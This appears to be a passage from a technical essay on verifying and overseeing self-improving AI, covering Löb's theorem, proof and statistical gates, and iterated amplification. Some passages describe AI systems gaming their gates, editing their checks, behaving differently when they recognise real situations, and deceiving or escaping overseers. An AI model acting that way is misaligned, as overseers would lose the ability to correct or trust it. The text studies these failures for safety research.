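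Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, states the theorem for Peano Arithmetic (PA), the standard axioms for whole numbers. PA ⊢ φ means that PA proves the statement φ, and □φ is the arithmetical statement that PA contains a proof of φ. The theorem says:

If PA ⊢ (□φ → φ), then PA ⊢ φ.

If PA proves "if φ is provable, then φ is true", PA also proves φ itself. So PA can prove this "if" statement only when it can prove φ anyway, even though we believe that whatever PA proves is true. If φ is "1 = 2", for example, PA would have to prove that it contains no proof of 1 = 2. That amounts to proving its own consistency, and Gödel had already shown that PA can do this only if it is inconsistent.

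Now take an agent that acts only when a proof system T, at least as strong as PA, proves that the action is safe:

1. The agent considers building a successor that follows the same rule with the same system T.
2. It can't list everything the successor will do, so it must prove a general statement, that any action *a* the successor takes is safe.
3. By reading the successor's code, it proves that the successor takes *a* only if T proves *a* safe. In symbols, takes(*a*) → □safe(*a*).
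4. To finish the argument, it needs □safe(*a*) → safe(*a*) for every action.
5. By Löb's theorem, if T proved this for every action, T would also prove that every action is safe, including poisoning the water supply.

A sound agent therefore can't complete the argument, so it can't approve even an exact copy of itself on these grounds. This is a more serious problem than rejecting some safe changes, which one might accept as an unavoidable result of requiring proofs.

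The same theorem can help programs cooperate. Levine describes FairBot, a program that cooperates with another program only if it can prove that the other will cooperate back. Two FairBots that read each other's code cooperate, even though each one's choice depends on the other's. Let φ be the statement "both cooperate". If a proof of φ exists, each FairBot will find it and cooperate, so PA proves □φ → φ. By Löb's theorem, PA then proves φ. This works because finding the proof makes the FairBots cooperate, whereas proving that an action is safe does not make it safe.

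### Ways round the obstacle

The simplest solution is to give the parent a stronger proof system than its successor. Let T₁ be T plus the assumption that everything T proves is true, let T₂ be T₁ plus the same assumption about T₁, and so on. An agent using T₅₀ can approve a successor using T₄₉, which can approve one using T₄₈. After 50 generations, the successor uses T itself and can't approve another successor of this kind.

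This brings back a limit on the number of changes. A thousand levels would last nearly three years at one generation a day, but only a second at one per millisecond. A developer can avoid running out by starting with a trillion trillion levels, which are as easy to specify as 50. But each parent could still approve only successors that reason from weaker assumptions than its own.

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff also found more technical constructions. In one, the number of remaining levels is an unspecified constant, so parent and successor can follow the same rule indefinitely. They considered the underlying puzzle only partly solved. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) accepts that the obstacle rules out full certification of a successor and settles for approximate trust over a limited period.

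Each approach gives something up:

| Approach | What it gives up |
|---|---|
| Each successor uses a weaker proof system | Successors that reason as strongly as their parents |
| The number of levels stays unspecified | A clear statement of how far the trust extends |
| Every successor submits its proofs to the original checker | Any improvement to the checker |
| Approximate trust for a limited period | Certainty, and any assurance after the period ends |
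| Probability instead of proof | Protection against small risks that add up |

### Trust based on probability

Löb's theorem concerns what a system can prove, but an agent might consider it 99.9% likely that its successor's conclusions are true without being able to prove it. Stuart Armstrong pointed out in 2013 that the theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning, but he didn't show that probabilistic agents would tile, meaning that they would approve building successors with the same decision criteria.

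Accepting changes that are only probably safe brings back the small risks that proofs were meant to remove, and these risks add up over many changes. To keep the total risk below 1% over a billion changes, the risk per change would have to be about one in 100 billion.

Demski and colleagues sketched tiling results for such agents in 2025. They say an agent trusts another agent, or its later self, if it would not prefer to modify that agent or later self when given the chance. Their agents use updateless decision theory, under which an agent chooses the action it would have committed to before learning its situation.

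In the simplest case, the agent chooses its whole policy at once, deciding how it will respond to everything it might observe. For every plan that involves self-modification, another plan produces the same behaviour without it. If only behaviour affects utility, the two plans are equally good, so the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. However, no real agent can work out all of its decisions in advance, and an agent that did so would not need to trust its later self.

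Their more realistic theorem covers an agent that decides one step at a time. Such an agent can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose it must press a red or green button twice. Someone erases its memory of the first press before the second, but it always knows which press it is making. It receives $10 for pressing green twice, $5 for pressing red twice and nothing otherwise. If it thinks the chance that it presses green the other time is below one in three, it prefers red, so it could gain by rewriting itself to press green both times.

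The theorem assumes that no such coordination problems arise. It also assumes that a self-modification changes exactly one of the agent's responses and can't force further self-modifications. These conditions exclude most of what makes self-improvement recursive. The agent must also know how good its best future action will be before it knows which action that is. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing the value of your next chess move before you know the move.

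A follow-up, *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, relaxes this last assumption. If the agent misjudges the value by at most ε, it prefers self-modification by at most ε, and its average error approaches zero as it learns. But a low average error still allows rare disasters. An agent that makes a serious mistake in rounds 10, 100, 1,000 and so on makes only six in a million rounds, but any of them could be a rewrite it can't undo. Demski and colleagues add that an agent can't fully learn the value of a permanent change from experience, because it never observes all the consequences.

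Both works look to logical induction, a 2016 method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has proved or refuted. Levine describes it as a market in such statements, whose prices no trader with limited computing power can exploit for unlimited profit at limited risk. It would let an agent have degrees of confidence in conclusions its successor has not yet reached. But its early probabilities can be almost arbitrary, which is awkward for a decision theory that relies on early commitments.

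These theorems show that the agent has no positive reason to change how it decides, but not that it is safe. They apply whether its goals are good or bad, and they allow changes that leave it equally well off.

### Guaranteed safe AI

People who trust a proof system do not need it to vouch for itself. A gate outside the AI can therefore use a fixed proof system, and the AI doesn't have to trust its own successor. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple and colleagues, describes a family of designs with three components:

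- A world model describes how the AI and its surroundings affect each other.
- A safety specification says which outcomes are acceptable.
- A verifier shows that the AI meets the specification according to the world model, through a proof or a reliable upper limit on the probability of a violation.

Suppose an AI controls the floodgates of a reservoir, and the specification requires the water never to rise above 10 metres. In the world model, rain raises the level by at most 30 centimetres an hour, and the gates take two hours to open, after which the level falls. A controller that starts opening them at 9 metres lets the water reach 9.6 metres at most. The verifier can require a proof that each new controller will keep to the 10-metre limit, however often the controller is replaced.

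If a storm raises the level by 60 centimetres an hour, the water reaches 10.2 metres, even though the proof contains no mistake. The developers could have assumed heavier rain and opened the gates at 8.8 metres, but they would then have stored less water. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* recommends such conservative assumptions where they are feasible. It requires the world model to cover every future effect relevant to the specification, but the model doesn't have to be complete.

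The main criticism is that nobody can write such a model for a general-purpose AI. Engineers have rainfall records, but no comparable data on what an AI much more persuasive than any person could talk its operators into. A model of rain and gates would not include the possibility that a more capable controller convinces an engineer to keep the gates shut. The design copes well with many changes or fast ones, but one large change can create dangers that the model leaves out.

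A proof that only limits the probability of a violation has the same weakness. A verifier might show that, according to the model, the chance of a violation is at most one in a million. If there is a 1% chance that the model omits something disastrous, the real risk could be about 1%, and no further work on the proof would reduce it.

*Safeguarded AI*, a £59 million programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), set out to develop this approach. ARIA originally planned a "gatekeeper", an AI that would use scientific world models and proofs to reduce the risks of other AI agents. It wanted to give AI the kind of safety guarantee that people expect of nuclear power and passenger aviation. One part of the programme would develop a common language and platform for models and proofs. Another would use leading AI systems to help experts write the models and to train verifiable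 systems. The rest would apply the results.

ARIA (2025) has since dropped its selection process for the machine-learning part of the plan and widened the platform into a toolkit for mathematical assurance, with uses in software, hardware and multi-agent AI systems. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI programme thesis v2* explains that AI agents can now produce more code in an hour than a team of people once produced in months, and that methods for checking the code have fallen behind. The programme will probably focus first on cybersecurity and microelectronics, and Dalrymple is handing over its leadership.

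A world model is much easier to write in these fields because, for example, a chip's designers have an exact description of its logic, while nobody has such a description of a city or a company's staff. The new tools could make the software around a self-improving AI far more reliable, but a gatekeeper for AI in general would still need a model of the wider world.

### What better theorem provers change

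When Schmidhuber proposed the Gödel machine, he had to answer the objection that AI couldn't prove nontrivial theorems without human help at crucial points. That objection is now out of date. Levine describes an "industrial" mathematics in which AI systems contribute to discoveries and often produce proofs that a computer can check. Duclaux and colleagues have built an automated system that writes machine-checked cooperation proofs for pairs of FairBot-style programs.

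These advances make a proof gate much faster to run. If an AI can prove in an hour that a change is safe, where specialists would need a year, it can supply proofs for 8,760 changes a year instead of one. Operators do not have to trust the AI that finds the proof, because checking a proof is mechanical. A small, simple program can reject an invalid proof even if it comes from a system far more intelligent than its developers. Unlike most barriers, the gate does not weaken as the system behind it improves, as long as the checker has no bugs and the system cannot alter it.

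Better provers don't help people decide what to prove. In one of Levine's examples, an AI tool for proving inequalities returns a correct formal proof of a weaker statement than the mathematician intended. A safety specification can have a similar gap. If the rule for the reservoir covers only the water gauge reading, a controller can satisfy it by jamming the gauge at 9 metres. A more capable system has more ways to meet the wording of a rule without meeting its purpose.

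A prover also cannot make a world model accurate. Levine imagines a pizza-delivery drone with a harmless goal and a map that mislabels a highway as the delivery address. Even with a correct proof that it always goes where its map directs it, the drone would deliver the pizza to the highway. No amount of computing power removes the limits that Löb's theorem places on what a system can prove about itself.

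Changes to neural networks, which are central to modern AI, are the hardest to prove safe. Even the engineers who train these networks often can't follow their reasoning. A prover may be able to show that a small network's output stays within certain limits, but it can't show that a network is honest, because honesty has no agreed mathematical definition. For now, developers who want to retrain these networks have to accept weaker evidence than a proof.

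## Testing every change, and what tests cannot promise

Developers who can't prove that a retrained network is safe can still test it. A testing gate runs the current version and the proposed one on the same sample of tasks and installs the new version only if it does better by a wide enough margin. As with a proof requirement, every change has to wait for the result, however quickly the system proposes it. But a worse version will sometimes do better on the sample by luck. Whether the gate works at any speed depends on how these errors accumulate.

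### Why a fixed error rate is not enough

Suppose a gate wrongly approves one bad proposal in a million. If the system makes one bad proposal a day, the chance that at least one gets through in a year is about 0.04%. If it makes one every millisecond, the chance is about 97% after an hour, because the gate has judged 3.6 million of them by then. A developer who accepts the first figure is relying on an estimate of how often the system will make bad proposals.

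A stricter gate only postpones the problem. At one error in a billion, the risk at the faster pace is 0.4% after an hour, 8% after a day and 93% after a month.

### An error budget

The solution is to make each test stricter than the last, so that the error rates add up to a finite total even if the tests never end. For example, the *k*-th test can have an error rate of δ / (*k*(*k* + 1)), where δ is the total risk the developer is willing to accept. After *n* tests the rates add up to δ × *n* / (*n* + 1), which is always less than δ. The chance of at least one false acceptance is at most this sum, whether or not the tests are independent. A developer can therefore set δ at 5% without knowing how many changes the system will propose.

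The price is that later tests need more evidence. Suppose each comparison between the two versions gives a difference between −1 and 1, and the new version is better by 0.05 on average in the sample. A standard result, Hoeffding's inequality, implies that a test with error rate α can accept the change after about 2 ln(1/α) / 0.05² comparisons:

| Test | Permitted error rate | Budget spent so far | Comparisons needed |
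|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 2.5% | 2.5% | 2,950 |
| 10th | 0.045% | 4.5% | 6,160 |
| 1,000th | 1 in 20 million | 4.995% | 13,450 |
| 1,000,000th | 1 in 20 trillion | Just under 5% | 24,500 |

The millionth test needs only about eight times as much evidence as the first. The size of the gain matters far more, since detecting one half as large takes four times as many comparisons. If the comparisons run one at a time and each takes a second, the first test takes 49 minutes and the millionth takes nearly seven hours.

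### The Statistical Gödel Machine

*SGM* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) uses an error budget of this kind in its Statistical Gödel Machine, which relies on statistical evidence instead of the proof that Schmidhuber's original design required. A screening test that takes little compute first discards unpromising changes. The rest go to a confirmation test on separately drawn data. In the version that uses the budget most efficiently, only the confirmation tests count against it.

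The gate can measure evidence as the winnings of an imaginary gambler. The gambler starts with one unit of money and bets a fixed fraction of the total, such as 20%, on the new version in every comparison. A win multiplies the total by 1.2 and a loss multiplies it by 0.8. If the new version is no better than the old one, the gambler can't expect a profit, and the chance of ever reaching 40 units is at most one in 40. The gate can therefore accept the change as soon as the gambler has 40 units, with at most a 2.5% chance of accepting a version that is no better. The gate may check the total after every comparison and stop early, although doing this would invalidate an ordinary significance test.

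A new version that wins 62.5% of its comparisons will typically take the gambler to 40 units in about 120 bets. But if it wins only 55%, a typical run of 100 bets has 55 wins and 45 losses and leaves the gambler with 0.99 units. The improvement is real, but a 20% stake is too large for such a small advantage, so the gate will usually fail to detect it.

Wu and colleagues tested the design on 2,000 simulated runs of a program that chooses how finely to divide a curve when estimating the area under it. At one accuracy setting, a gate that relied on screening alone accepted at least one bad change in 76.5% of runs. The gate with an error budget accepted none, and the program's final success rate rose from 75.8% to 77.7%, but this gate needed about nine times as many evaluations. A gate that gave every confirmation test the same 5% error rate also accepted no bad changes, and needed slightly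 fewer evaluations than the gate with an error budget.

In a second set of simulations, with 40 rounds per run, the gate with a budget made a false acceptance in 0.15–0.20% of runs, and the gate with a fixed rate did so in 3.35–3.95%. Nearly all the extra false acceptances were of changes that had no effect, not harmful ones. The budget also blocked useful changes. When the largest improvements available were worth 0.10, the gate with a budget accepted an average of 0.32 improvements per run and the other gate 1.3. Forty rounds are too few for the budget to justify losing these improvements, but false acceptances become more likely with more tests. With a fixed error rate of 5%, 100 independent tests of worthless changes could produce at least one false acceptance more than 99% of the time.

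There is little evidence from real machine learning. In one run, Wu and colleagues trained an image classifier and let a simple program propose new learning rates for further training. The first proposal improved accuracy by 11.9 percentage points over its parent in 25,000 paired comparisons, and the gate accepted it. The second had looked 0.4 points better in development but was very slightly worse in confirmation, so the gate rejected it. Two decisions are too few to show how often the gate errs. The first version of the work, from October 2025, also reported a certified gain of 5.5 points on CIFAR-100, a standard image dataset. A later revision attributes that figure to a different baseline and puts the properly paired gain at 1.5 points.

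An error budget limits the chance of accepting a change that makes the system no better on the chosen measure, but not how bad that change can be. A false acceptance counts the same whether the update lowers accuracy by 0.1 points or wipes the operators' backups. If the measure is accuracy, wiping the backups may not count as an error at all.

### Limiting the share of bad changes

An error budget for the whole run can be so strict that the system hardly improves. In *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees*, Gao, Qi and Cui (2026) propose limiting the "false evolution rate" instead, which is the expected share of accepted updates that lower the system's true score by at least some tolerance. In their main experiments, on average no more than 30% of accepted updates could lower the score by 0.10 or more on a scale from 0 to 1.

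Their gate, TRUST, uses the same kind of betting test but relaxes it after each acceptance, because one more bad update would then be a smaller share of all accepted updates. For example, with a 30% budget spread evenly over 30 rounds, the first test has an error rate of 1%, and the gambler must reach 100 units. After four acceptances, the permitted rate is 5% and the target falls to 20 units. A language model also reads the history of the run and assigns more of the budget to promising updates. Poor assignments may slow the system's improvement, but the guarantee still holds because the model only divides up a fixed budget.

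Gao and colleagues tested TRUST on agents that rewrote their own prompts, memory and working procedures but not their underlying language model. They used three benchmarks: HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several documents; DROP, which combines reading with arithmetic; and APPS, a set of programming problems. They tested two language models on each benchmark, making six settings, and ran each gate five times per setting, for 30 rounds each time. The table gives averages over the six settings. Its first column of figures counts every accepted update that failed to improve the true score, which is a stricter standard than the guarantee.

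| Gate | Accepted updates that were not improvements | Real improvements accepted | Final gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept any higher test score | 45.6% | 51% | 23.6 points |
| Test each update separately (PACE) | 1.1% | 8% | 22.4 points |
| TRUST | 2.8% | 14% | 24.8 points |
| Statistical Gödel Machine, Hoeffding test | 0% | 0.6% | 2.8 points |
| Statistical Gödel Machine, Bernstein test | None accepted | 0% | 0 points |

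TRUST finished only 1.2 points ahead of the gate that accepted any higher score, and it finished behind it in two of the six settings. Its advantage was clearer in stability, where the largest fall in true score during a run averaged 0.05 points, compared with 5 points for the simpler gate.

The Statistical Gödel Machine did badly partly because the validation set had only 200 examples. By the Hoeffding formula, 200 comparisons can confirm a gain only if it is about 19 points or more, even in the first and easiest test.

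Limiting the share of bad updates is a much weaker safety measure than limiting the chance of accepting any bad update. If the system accepts 1,000 updates, a 30% limit allows an average of 300 bad ones, so faster self-improvement brings more harm in the same period. The tolerance also lets losses add up, since ten updates that each lost nine points would ruin the system without any of them counting as bad. Developers also have to choose the number of rounds beforehand. These terms may be reasonable for an agent that answers questions, because a later update can make up for a bad one, but they would not be reasonable for changes that could remove a pause button.

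### A cap on capacity

A system that keeps seeing its results on the same test examples can learn to do well on those examples in particular. TRUST corrects for this, and the developer has to choose the size of the correction. *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2025) instead restricts what the system can become.

They illustrate the danger with a learner that uses a polynomial to separate two classes of points on a line, and raises the polynomial's degree whenever this improves its results. Each step looks justified. But with 20 training points, a polynomial of degree 19 can reproduce any labels, including random ones, so a perfect fit no longer shows that the learner has found a pattern. The standard measure of this flexibility is the VC dimension, the largest number of examples that a family of models can label in every possible way. For polynomials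 of degree *d* on a line, it is *d* + 1.

Wang and colleagues prove that a self-modifying system keeps the usual guarantee of learning from a finite sample, whatever the source of the data, only if there is a fixed limit on the VC dimension of everything it could become. Limiting each version separately is not enough, because a collection of simple families can be very flexible as a whole. Their "Two-Gate" rule accepts a change only if it meets two conditions:

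- The new version belongs to a family of models that the developer chose before looking at the validation data, and the family's VC dimension is at most *K*.
- Its error on the validation data is lower than the old version's by at least 2ε + τ.

Here ε is a margin of error and τ is the smallest improvement worth having. With high probability, the validation errors of all models in the family are simultaneously within ε of their true errors. The system can therefore test any number of these models on the same validation data without weakening the guarantee or making the tests stricter. Each accepted change lowers the true error by at least τ, which limits the number of accepted changes. If the error starts at 30%, the best model in the family has an error of 10%, and τ is one percentage point, the system can make at most 20 changes.

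The difficulty is the size of ε, which is roughly √(*K* / *n*) for *n* validation examples, ignoring a constant and a small term for the confidence level. With a *K* of 1,000 and a million examples, ε is about three points, so the gate rejects any change that looks less than about six points better. With a *K* of one billion, which is reasonable for networks with billions of adjustable weights, the same ε would take a trillion examples. Wang and colleagues note that deep learning often works far better than such worst-case calculations predict, but a developer who relies on that loses the guarantee.

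The rule also fails if the system can edit the gate, the same problem that made Lenat protect part of Eurisko's code. A second gate could check changes to the first, but it would need protection too, and Wang and colleagues do not claim to have solved this.

Like any fixed set of tests, all of these designs can also miss a new ability that a large change brings. An error budget doesn't help, because it covers only errors caused by random sampling.

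### The candidate that defeats any gate

A gate that examines the proposed program itself would avoid sampling error, but *The Self-Improvement Problem* proves that it can't be perfect either. If the gate is an ordinary computer program that always reaches a decision, it can't be both sound and complete for every program a system might propose.

The proof uses a very simple score. A program scores 1 if it stops and outputs 1 when given the input 0, and otherwise it scores 0. Suppose the current program outputs 0, so that its score is 0, and take any gate at all. The candidate to replace it works as follows:

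1. It runs the gate on a description of itself.
2. If the gate accepts it, it outputs 0.
3. If the gate rejects it, it outputs 1.

The logician Stephen Kleene proved that a program can refer to its own code in this way. If the gate accepts the candidate, the candidate scores 0 and is no improvement, so the gate isn't sound. If the gate rejects it, the candidate scores 1 and would have been an improvement, so the gate isn't complete. The work includes a version of the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step.

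The developer can't get around this limit by asking only for a procedure that finds one improvement whenever the system has proposed any, even if the procedure can read the code that generates the proposals. That code can propose a single candidate that is an improvement only if the procedure doesn't choose it. Making the gate partly random doesn't help either. If it erred at most a third of the time on every candidate, another program could work through all its possible coin tosses, take the majority decision and so be a perfect gate, which is impossible. Keeping the gate secret may stop a particular system from constructing a candidate that defeats it, but such a candidate still exists, and a system can learn to predict what the gate will decide from the gate's past decisions.

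The theorem doesn't cover a gate that consults people, because a person is not a computable procedure in the required sense. But this is no evidence that human judgement would be good, and using a human reviewer brings back the limit on time per change.

The candidate is less alarming in practice than it sounds. It is good only if nobody uses it, so rejecting it loses nothing of value. The theorem covers the worst case and doesn't estimate how often a reasonable gate would be wrong about ordinary updates. The more realistic danger is a system that learns what its gate tests for and produces updates to match.

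### A rising score and a worse system

A developer can escape the theorem by setting limits. Suppose the gate considers at most a fixed number of proposals, runs each for at most *T* steps and counts only what the program achieves in that time. The gate can then try them all. The self-referring candidate no longer works, because it has to run the gate inside itself and the gate takes more than *T* steps. The candidate can't finish within the limit, so it scores 0 and the gate rejects it.

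Within these limits the gate is sound and complete, but only for the score it measures. *The Self-Improvement Problem* shows how the measured score and the true one can come apart with a series of updates, here for ten tasks:

| Version | Correct within the time limit | Correct but too slow | Wrong | Measured score | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| After 1 update | 1 | 8 | 1 | 1 | 9 |
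| After 2 updates | 2 | 6 | 2 | 2 | 8 |
| After 3 updates | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 7 |
| After 4 updates | 4 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| After 5 updates | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Each update makes the program faster on one task and breaks another that it had been solving slowly. The gate measures only the gain, so it accepts all five updates. This happens without deception or any random measurement error that an error budget could control. With more tasks, the decline could continue for as many updates as there are pairs of tasks.

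To fix this, the developer can occasionally repeat the evaluation with a longer time limit, so that slow correct answers count and the loss becomes visible. As with the improvements counter, the developer should schedule these checks by the number of accepted updates rather than by elapsed time. Even then, a system might learn when the longer checks take place, and nobody yet knows how quickly its scores under the two limits could diverge if it adapted to the schedule.

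### What a finite budget costs a classifier

An error budget can be safe over any number of changes, but the system may improve very little under it. Scrivens (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, calculates how little when the gate is a classifier, which uses certain features of a proposed change to label it "safe" or "unsafe", as a spam filter sorts email.

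Scrivens's central assumption is that safe and unsafe changes overlap, so no combination of features occurs only among safe ones. Under this assumption, the gate can accept fewer unsafe changes only if it also accepts fewer safe ones, and it can avoid accepting any unsafe changes only by rejecting everything. Scrivens also assumes that a change adjusts continuous quantities, such as a network's weights, and, for the main theorem, that the mix of proposals stays the same over time.

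For the numerical results, the feature values of safe and unsafe changes follow two normal distributions, with averages Δ standard deviations apart. If *B* is the error budget and *N* the number of changes, the greatest number of safe changes that any classifier can expect to accept is

*N* × Φ(Φ⁻¹(*B* / *N*) + Δ),

where Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below *x*. Take a million changes, a budget of 1 and a Δ of 1. The permitted error rate is one in a million, so the gate has to set its threshold 4.75 standard deviations above the average unsafe change. That is still 3.75 above the average safe one, and only 0.0087% of safe changes pass. Even if all million proposals were safe, the gate would accept about 87. Scrivens compares this with a sound verifier, which approves only what it can prove safe and, in this example, can do so for half of all safe changes:

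| Changes proposed | Most that a classifier can accept | Accepted by the verifier |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9 | 50 |
| 1,000 | 18 | 500 |
| 10,000 | 33 | 5,000 |
| 100,000 | 55 | 50,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 87 | 500,000 |

A budget of 1 is also generous, because if all million proposals were unsafe, the chance of at least one false acceptance would be about 63%. With a budget of 5%, the classifier would accept about eight changes instead of 87, by the same formula. A separation of 1 may be generous too, since Scrivens reports measured separations between 0.059 and 0.091 in three physical control systems. At those values, a classifier with a budget of 1 would accept fewer than two safe changes in a million.

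Scrivens proves a stronger result for schedules in which the error rate for the *n*th change falls at least as fast as 1/*n*^*p* for some *p* above 1. The expected number of safe changes the classifier accepts is then finite, so the system eventually stops improving. The schedule δ / *k*(*k* + 1) is one example. With a total of 5% and a separation of 1, a classifier using it would accept fewer than one safe change on average, however long it ran.

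The exception is a schedule that falls more slowly but still has a finite total, such as 1/(*n* ln² *n*). The best classifier may then keep accepting safe changes forever, but acceptances become extremely rare because the limits in the table apply to every way of dividing the budget. The results also don't apply if the features separate safe from unsafe changes perfectly, or if developers restrict the system to changes they have already vetted.

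### When more evidence helps

Scrivens holds the separation between safe and unsafe changes constant, while a test with more comparisons increases it. This is why these figures seem to contradict the earlier calculation, in which the millionth test needed only eight times as much evidence as the first and could still accept a five-point gain. If the overlap comes from random measurement error, 23 independent measurements would raise a separation of 1 to √23, or about 4.8. By the same formula, the classifier could then accept slightly more than half of all safe changes, about as many as the verifier.

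Wu and colleagues reach a compatible conclusion about their own gate. If each test uses evidence that is limited in a precise sense, and the error rates have a finite total, the expected number of acceptances is finite. They add that a gate may avoid this limit if it gathers more evidence as it goes along. For tests of up to 512 observations, their bound is 2⁵¹² times the error budget, which is far too large to predict when improvement would stop in practice.

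For safety, it therefore matters why a dangerous change resembles a safe one. If the test results are noisy, developers can run more tests. But the two versions may behave identically on every available test because they differ only in situations that nobody has thought of or that the system recognises as real. In that case, repeating the same tests won't distinguish them. The limits that Scrivens calculates apply fully in this second case, which is the more likely one for a large change or a deceptive system.

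### A sound gate may refuse good changes

Scrivens's verifier accepts no unsafe changes and half of the safe ones. This is consistent with the proof that no gate is perfect, because that proof rules out only gates that are both sound (they accept no unsafe changes) and complete (they accept every safe one). A gate that rejects everything is sound. So is a gate that accepts only changes with a valid proof of improvement, although *The Self-Improvement Problem* shows that any such gate misses infinitely many real improvements. Scrivens's verifier is also sound, and it accepts more safe changes than either of these gates, but not all of them.

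In the simplest version, the developers begin with a system they have verified as safe, with some margin, on a fixed set of situations. They also need a Lipschitz constant, which bounds how much the system's behaviour can change per unit change in its parameters. Dividing the margin by this constant gives a distance, and the verifier accepts any new version whose parameters lie within that distance of the original. For example, if a robot stays at least 30 centimetres from every obstacle, and a parameter change of one unit can shift its path by at most 10 metres, any change smaller than 0.03 units is safe in those situations. The check is quick, and repeating it a million times adds no risk.

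Scrivens tested this on GPT-2, a 2019 language model with 124 million parameters, by changing about 147,000 added parameters. A version counted as safe if its perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, stayed below twice the starting value. All 50 sampled versions within the permitted distance passed, and the gate would have accepted about 35% of safe changes. But Scrivens estimated the Lipschitz constant from 100 random probes and multiplied it by five for safety, so the guarantee holds only if that inflated estimate is high enough. Scrivens had a proved constant only for systems with up to 17,408 parameters. Fifty passes are also compatible with a failure rate of nearly 6%. The worst of the 50 versions raised perplexity by only 0.05, so the test is weak evidence about changes large enough to matter. Whether perplexity doubles is also a poor measure of whether a system is dangerous.

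The count of 500,000 acceptances also doesn't measure how much the system improves, because all of them could be tiny adjustments around the same starting point. For a model with seven billion parameters, Scrivens calculates that only about two ordinary training steps would fit within the permitted distance. To go further, the developers would have to verify a new starting point, with its own margin and its own set of situations. After a large gain in ability, they would need a judge able to understand what the new system can do.

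## Overseers that improve along with the system

Christiano proposes building the overseer of a much more capable system from that system's previous version, instead of using a person working alone, so that the overseer gains ability whenever the system does. This approach keeps each step small and keeps the overseer ahead of the system it oversees at that step. It is the main alternative to designing for a jump in capability of any size, as the omnipotence test does by requiring a design that would stay safe even if the system had unlimited power.

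### Amplification and distillation

Christiano's scheme, iterated distillation and amplification (IDA), starts with an ordinary human overseer. If the goal is an AI personal assistant, it works like this:

1. A person trains a first model, A₀, to imitate how they would do an assistant's work.
2. The person takes on harder jobs with the help of many copies of A₀. One copy looks for a meeting time, another balances the budget, and the person combines the results. This is amplification. The team is slower and more expensive than a single copy but makes better decisions.
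3. Developers train a new model, A₁, to produce the team's answers directly. This is distillation, and it gives them one fast model with roughly the team's ability.
4. The person works with copies of A₁, the new team trains A₂, and so on.

Suppose A₀ contributes nothing, each team has one person and two copies of the latest model, and the imitation is perfect. The model then does the work of one person after one round, 1,023 people after ten rounds and more than a billion after 30.

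*AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification* (2017) compares IDA to AlphaGo Zero, a program that taught itself the board game Go. Its neural network suggests moves, a search looks ahead to find better ones, and the network learns to predict the search's choices. The rules of Go determine who has won, but IDA has no such outside signal and relies on the team's judgement.

The safety argument is an induction. The first model, A₀, is aligned, meaning it has the aims people intend, because it imitates a person. If a model is aligned, a person working with copies of it forms an overseer that is also aligned and more capable than the model alone. This overseer can train the next model and correct its mistakes, so the next model is aligned too.

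Each step of the induction can fail. A group of well-behaved copies might produce a bad plan that no single copy would have proposed, and distillation might pass on the group's skills without its aims. One commenter on the AlphaGo Zero comparison considers safe distillation the hardest part of the scheme, because an ordinary training step doesn't guarantee safety.

*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) showed that iterated amplification can learn complex behaviour efficiently in algorithmic tasks. These tasks break down neatly into smaller ones, but it is much less clear that people can break down a question such as "Is this successor safe?" in the same way.

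### The small-step assumption

The induction shows that the team is more capable than the old model, but the team has to oversee the new one. Suppose a person working with several copies of the old model is twice as capable as one copy. They can probably oversee a new model that is 1.5 times as capable as the old one, but the induction doesn't show that they can oversee one that is three times as capable. Such a large jump is less likely if the new model is trained by imitation, since a model that only copies the team has no obvious way to get far ahead of it. If the team instead scores the model's answers and training rewards high scores, the model may learn to get high scores in ways the team doesn't understand.

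In the comments on Garrabrant's *Robustness to Scale* (2018), one researcher wrote that their own scheme probably relied on the assumption that a model isn't much better after *N* + 1 training updates than after *N*, and that this would probably hold. IDA relies on much the same assumption.

One commenter pointed out a problem with asymmetric games, in which the two sides need different skills, such as hiding flaws in a program and finding them. If each update makes a model 3% better at hiding flaws and 1% better at finding them, no single update looks alarming. But after 50 updates, the ratio of its hiding skill to its finding skill is 2.7 times what it was at the start. Another commenter, adamShimi, doubted that parts of a system would differ much in power if developers trained them in the same way.

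IDA can handle changes at any speed if the overseer is automatic. A model that has learned how the person divides up tasks can take the person's place, and the overseer then speeds up with the system. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) describes a version in which the amplified overseer inspects the model whenever the training target changes, so faster training brings more frequent inspections. If a person stays in the loop, training has to wait for them, which is slow but safe as long as it does wait.

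The scheme doesn't tolerate arbitrarily large changes. A new training algorithm might triple a model's ability between one inspection and the next, and the induction doesn't prevent this. Developers would need a separate limit on the size of each step and a way to measure that size before the new model becomes an overseer.

### How small errors add up

Many small steps also give errors many chances to enter. Suppose that in each round there is a fixed chance that the new model acquires a serious flaw, that its overseer misses the flaw, and that no later round repairs it. The table shows the chance that the system is still free of such flaws:

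| Chance of failure per round | After 10 rounds | After 100 rounds | After 1,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 0.1% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 0.01% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

To be 95% confident that the total risk over 1,000 rounds is below 1%, developers would need about 300,000 trials without a single failure.

The table may be too pessimistic, because later rounds can correct earlier mistakes, as Christiano expects corrigible agents to do. But an overseer that has inherited a flaw will have trouble noticing it in its successor.

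### How oversight weakens as the gap widens

In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) measured how well weaker models oversee stronger ones. They had language models play four games in which an overseer tries to stop an opponent from deceiving it or escaping, then rated the models on the Elo scale used in chess. If the opponent's rating is *d* points higher, the overseer wins with probability 1 / (1 + 10^(*d*/400)), so an overseer 400 points behind wins one game in 11.

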